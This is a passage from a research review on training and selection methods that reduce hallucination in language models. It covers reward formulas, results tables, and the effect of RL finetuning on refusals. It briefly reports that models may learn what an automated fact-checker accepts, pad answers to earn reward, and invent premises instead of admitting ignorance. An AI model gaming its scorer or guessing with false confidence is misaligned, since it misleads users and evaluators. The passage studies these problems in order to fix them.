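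Chen, Kulikov and colleagues moved from fixed pairs to online reinforcement learning, in which the model keeps writing new answers and a scorer rates them as it learns. They first cut VeriScore's time per answer from two minutes to under five seconds. Their reward for an answer with T claims, F of them correct, is

F/(T + 1) + λ · log(1 + F) + μ · J,

where J is 1 if a language model prefers the answer to one from the original model, and 0 otherwise. An answer in the wrong format gets −1. The answer with three correct claims out of three gets 0.75 from the first term, and the one with eight out of ten gets 0.73. With λ = 0.1, the second term reverses the order, to 0.89 and 0.95. With λ = 0.01, the shorter answer stays ahead.

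The researchers trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with several versions of this reward. The table gives averages over six sets of questions that call for long answers, and the last column shows how often GPT-4o preferred each trained model's answers to the original model's.

| Reward | Precision | Correct claims | Unsupported claims | Preferred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 45.0% | 23.5 | 22.1 | 50.0% |
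| Precision only | 69.7% | 30.0 | 10.1 | 43.5% |
| Precision and detail (λ = 0.01) | 74.5% | 38.3 | 10.5 | 36.9% |
| Precision and preference | 68.1% | 29.0 | 10.8 | 54.4% |
| All three (λ = 0.01) | 67.1% | 32.8 | 12.8 | 51.8% |
| All three (λ = 0.1) | 67.0% | 44.2 | 17.0 | 45.7% |

Rewarding precision and detail without preference gave the highest precision in the table but the least helpful answers, because the model padded them with true but barely relevant statements, as in the Leon Wildes example. Adding the preference term fixed this, though precision was one or two points lower than when rewarding precision alone. The main version more than halved the number of unsupported claims and increased the number of correct ones.

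DPO on pairs chosen by VeriScore reached almost the same precision, 67.8%, but GPT-4o preferred its answers only 37.8% of the time. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues credit the improvement to both their reward and online training, though their table suggests that the reward mattered more. With online training on precision alone, GPT-4o preferred the answers 43.5% of the time, about six points more than with DPO, and the preference term added another eleven points. No human checked the claims in this study, and the model may partly have learned what VeriScore accepts. The researchers ran the checks with different models in training and in the final evaluation, which reduces but doesn't remove that risk.

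Other reward designs handle the trade-off between truth and detail differently. *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (2025) combines a checklist of facts, prepared in advance for each question, with a general quality score and a penalty for excessive length. Chen, Asai and colleagues (2025), in *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*, give a reward of 1 if a retrieval-based check finds the whole output correct, and 0 otherwise. They report 39.3% fewer hallucinations in open-ended answers, with no loss in mathematics, code or following instructions, whereas rewards that gave partial credit lowered quality. By itself, an all-or-nothing reward favours short answers even more strongly than precision does, so the amount of detail in the answers matters as much as the drop in hallucinations.

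#### Rewarding "I don't know"

A model can also avoid a false claim by declining to make it. If a correct answer scores 1 and everything else scores 0, guessing never scores lower than admitting ignorance. *Reasoning Error from Known Fact* (2026) describes *TruthRL* (2025) as using separate reward values for correct answers, hallucinations and expressions of uncertainty. If these were 1, −1 and 0, answering would have a higher expected reward than expressing uncertainty only if the model was more than 50% likely to be right. A developer who considers errors worse than not answering could raise that threshold to 75% by changing the −1 to −3.

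A system that selects among candidates can decline to answer without any such training by requiring a minimum score, as Uesato and colleagues did. When GopherCite answered only the 70% of questions with the highest-scoring candidates, raters found more than 90% of its short factual answers and more than 80% of its longer explanations plausible and supported. The model's own probabilities worked less well than the scorer for deciding which questions to skip.

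### Selection and training on the same model

A few experiments compare the two approaches directly. In the most closely matched one, Chen, Thirukovalluru and colleagues used the claim vote both to select answers and to train a model. They selected the answer with the highest total, and to train, they used the highest- and lowest-scoring of 30 answers to each question as a DPO pair. They trained Phi-3-mini on LongFact questions and tested it on writing biographies. The numbers of right and wrong claims in this table are estimates, obtained by multiplying average precision by the average number of claims.

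| System | Precision | Right claims | Wrong claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model, one answer | 42.9% | 37 | 49 |
| Original model, selected answer | 45.7% | 39 | 46 |
| Trained model, one answer | 51.8% | 35 | 32 |
| Trained model, selected answer | 54.0% | 38 | 33 |
| Second round of training, one answer | 48.2% | 39 | 42 |
| Second round of training, selected answer | 51.8% | 48 | 45 |

Training raised precision by nearly nine points and selection by about three. The trained model made about a third fewer wrong claims but also slightly fewer right ones, while selection led to slightly fewer wrong claims and slightly more right ones. Combining training and selection gave the highest precision.

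Brevity alone doesn't explain the gain from training. When the researchers trained the model to prefer the shortest answer, it made only about 11 claims per biography, and precision stayed at 42.8%. The gain also depended on the model. With Llama-3-8B, the same training raised precision on biographies by only about two points, from 55.9% to 58.0%, while the number of claims went up.

Training a model to agree with itself does not always improve precision. After the second round, the model's answers agreed with one another more than after the first, but precision fell by 3.6 points. The researchers attribute the drop to overfitting to the training questions.

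Answer length may explain why selection did so little here. If an answer contains 85 independent claims, each with a 43% chance of being right, chance differences largely average out, and precision varies by only about five points between answers. Even a perfect scorer choosing the best of 30 answers would raise precision by about eleven points. With one claim per answer, the same scorer would find a correct answer almost every time.

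GopherCite's results suggest the opposite. Menick and colleagues trained one scorer on human ratings and used it both to select answers and to provide the reward for reinforcement learning. The table shows the percentage of answers that raters found plausible and supported. When selecting, they chose from 64 candidates, or from 16 for the reinforcement learning model's explanations.

| System | Short factual questions | Requests for explanations |
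|---|---|---|
| SFT, one answer | 50.4 | 36.4 |
| Reinforcement learning, one answer | 60.9 | 46.3 |
| SFT, selected answer | 80.0 | 57.9 |
| Reinforcement learning, selected answer | 74.8 | 66.9 |

On both sets, selection improved results at least twice as much as training did. Adding training to selection helped on explanations and hurt on short questions, but the sets had only 115 and 121 questions, so either difference could be chance. Menick and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning made the candidates less varied, and that more of the training was on explanations.

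*WebGPT* reports a similar pattern for a 175-billion-parameter model. People preferred the best of 64 answers from the imitation-trained model to a single answer from it 68% of the time. They preferred a single answer from a reinforcement learning model to that same baseline 58% of the time. Combining the two methods offered little improvement over selection alone. Accuracy was only one consideration in these preferences. The model could also visit different websites for each candidate answer, so there was more information to choose from as well as more text.

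These comparisons don't show that either approach is better in general. The scorers in the two older experiments had learned from human ratings and could read quoted evidence, while the claim vote had only the model's own answers. Reinforcement learning has also improved a lot since 2022. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues used VeriScore to pick the best of ten answers as SFT examples, but they report no results for selecting answers this way at inference time, which would have provided a modern test.

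### Whether rewarding right answers makes models invent more

Reasoning models get much of their skill from training that rewards correct answers in mathematics and code, and they seem to hallucinate more on other questions. On the six sets of questions used by Chen, Kulikov and colleagues, precision was 55.0% for DeepSeek-V3 and 44.7% for R1, the reasoning model built on it, and 51.4% for Qwen2.5-32B and 38.3% for its reasoning counterpart, QwQ-32B. QwQ made more correct claims as well as more false ones, but R1 made fewer correct claims than V3. GPT-4o still rated R1's answers above V3's 55% of the time and QwQ's above Qwen's 68% of the time, so win rates alone would not have revealed the drop in precision.

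These pairs of models differ in more than one stage of training, so comparing them can't show that the reward was responsible. In *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, Song, Shi and Zhao (2025) tested four open models before and after reinforcement learning on competition mathematics. The test questions had no answer, often because the researchers had used another model to remove a necessary fact. Every prompt included an instruction to reply "I don't know" if the model didn't know the answer.

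In one altered problem, someone writes consecutive positive integers on a blackboard and erases one, and the average of the rest is 35 7/17. The altered version omits the original's statement that the numbers start at 1, so many answers are possible. A model trained in the usual way assumed that there were 18 numbers, which the question doesn't state, and concluded that the erased number was 37. Its algebra was correct, so the trace was internally consistent but relied on an invented premise.

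Refusals fell for all four models. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct declined 30% of unanswerable word problems before training and 8% after. Most refusal rates after training were close to zero. The reward explains this well, since a refusal received 0, the same as a wrong answer, and a guess might receive 1.

This also leaves selection fewer refusals to choose from. If a model declines an unanswerable question 30% of the time, a set of 16 candidates almost always includes a refusal. If it declines 8% of the time, the set includes one only 74% of the time, and a majority vote would hardly ever return a refusal.

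Song and colleagues then replaced 10% of the training problems with unanswerable ones and rewarded the model for declining to answer them. The table shows the results for two of the models, in per cent. SelfAware consists of unanswerable factual questions, such as where all aliens are located.

| Model and training | Declined, word problems | Declined, SelfAware | Correct, GSM8K | Correct, AMC23 |
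|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, usual problems | 1 | 1 | 90 | 55 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, 10% unanswerable | 81 | 94 | 88 | 47 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, usual problems | 8 | 9 | 90 | 57 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, 10% unanswerable | 85 | 99 | 85 | 50 |

So the loss comes from what the reward leaves out, and a small change to the training data largely reverses it. The smallest model, with 1.5 billion parameters, learned to decline unanswerable problems only when they made up 30% of its training data.

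Song and colleagues conclude that the models learned to recognise the limits of their knowledge. Scores on SelfAware jumped after training on mathematics alone, but every question in that set is unanswerable, so a model that declined all factual questions would score 100%. The five sets of answerable questions were all mathematics or science problems, so the experiment doesn't show whether the models still answered factual questions they knew. Two of the researchers also checked a sample of the altered training problems by hand and judged about 13% faulty. Any faulty problems that could still be solved would have taught the models to decline too often.

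A system can also check for invented premises at inference time without choosing among candidates. *Audit-of-Understanding* (Abdaljalil, Serpedin and colleagues, 2025) prompts a model to list the facts it would need, mark each as supported by the question or missing, and then reason only from the supported ones. On the blackboard problem, the check should mark "there are 18 numbers" as missing. The paper reports accuracy gains of up to 30% on GSM8K over methods that include majority voting. Its proof that the method eliminates hallucination assumes that the check never makes a mistake, but the same model may invent a premise and then approve it.
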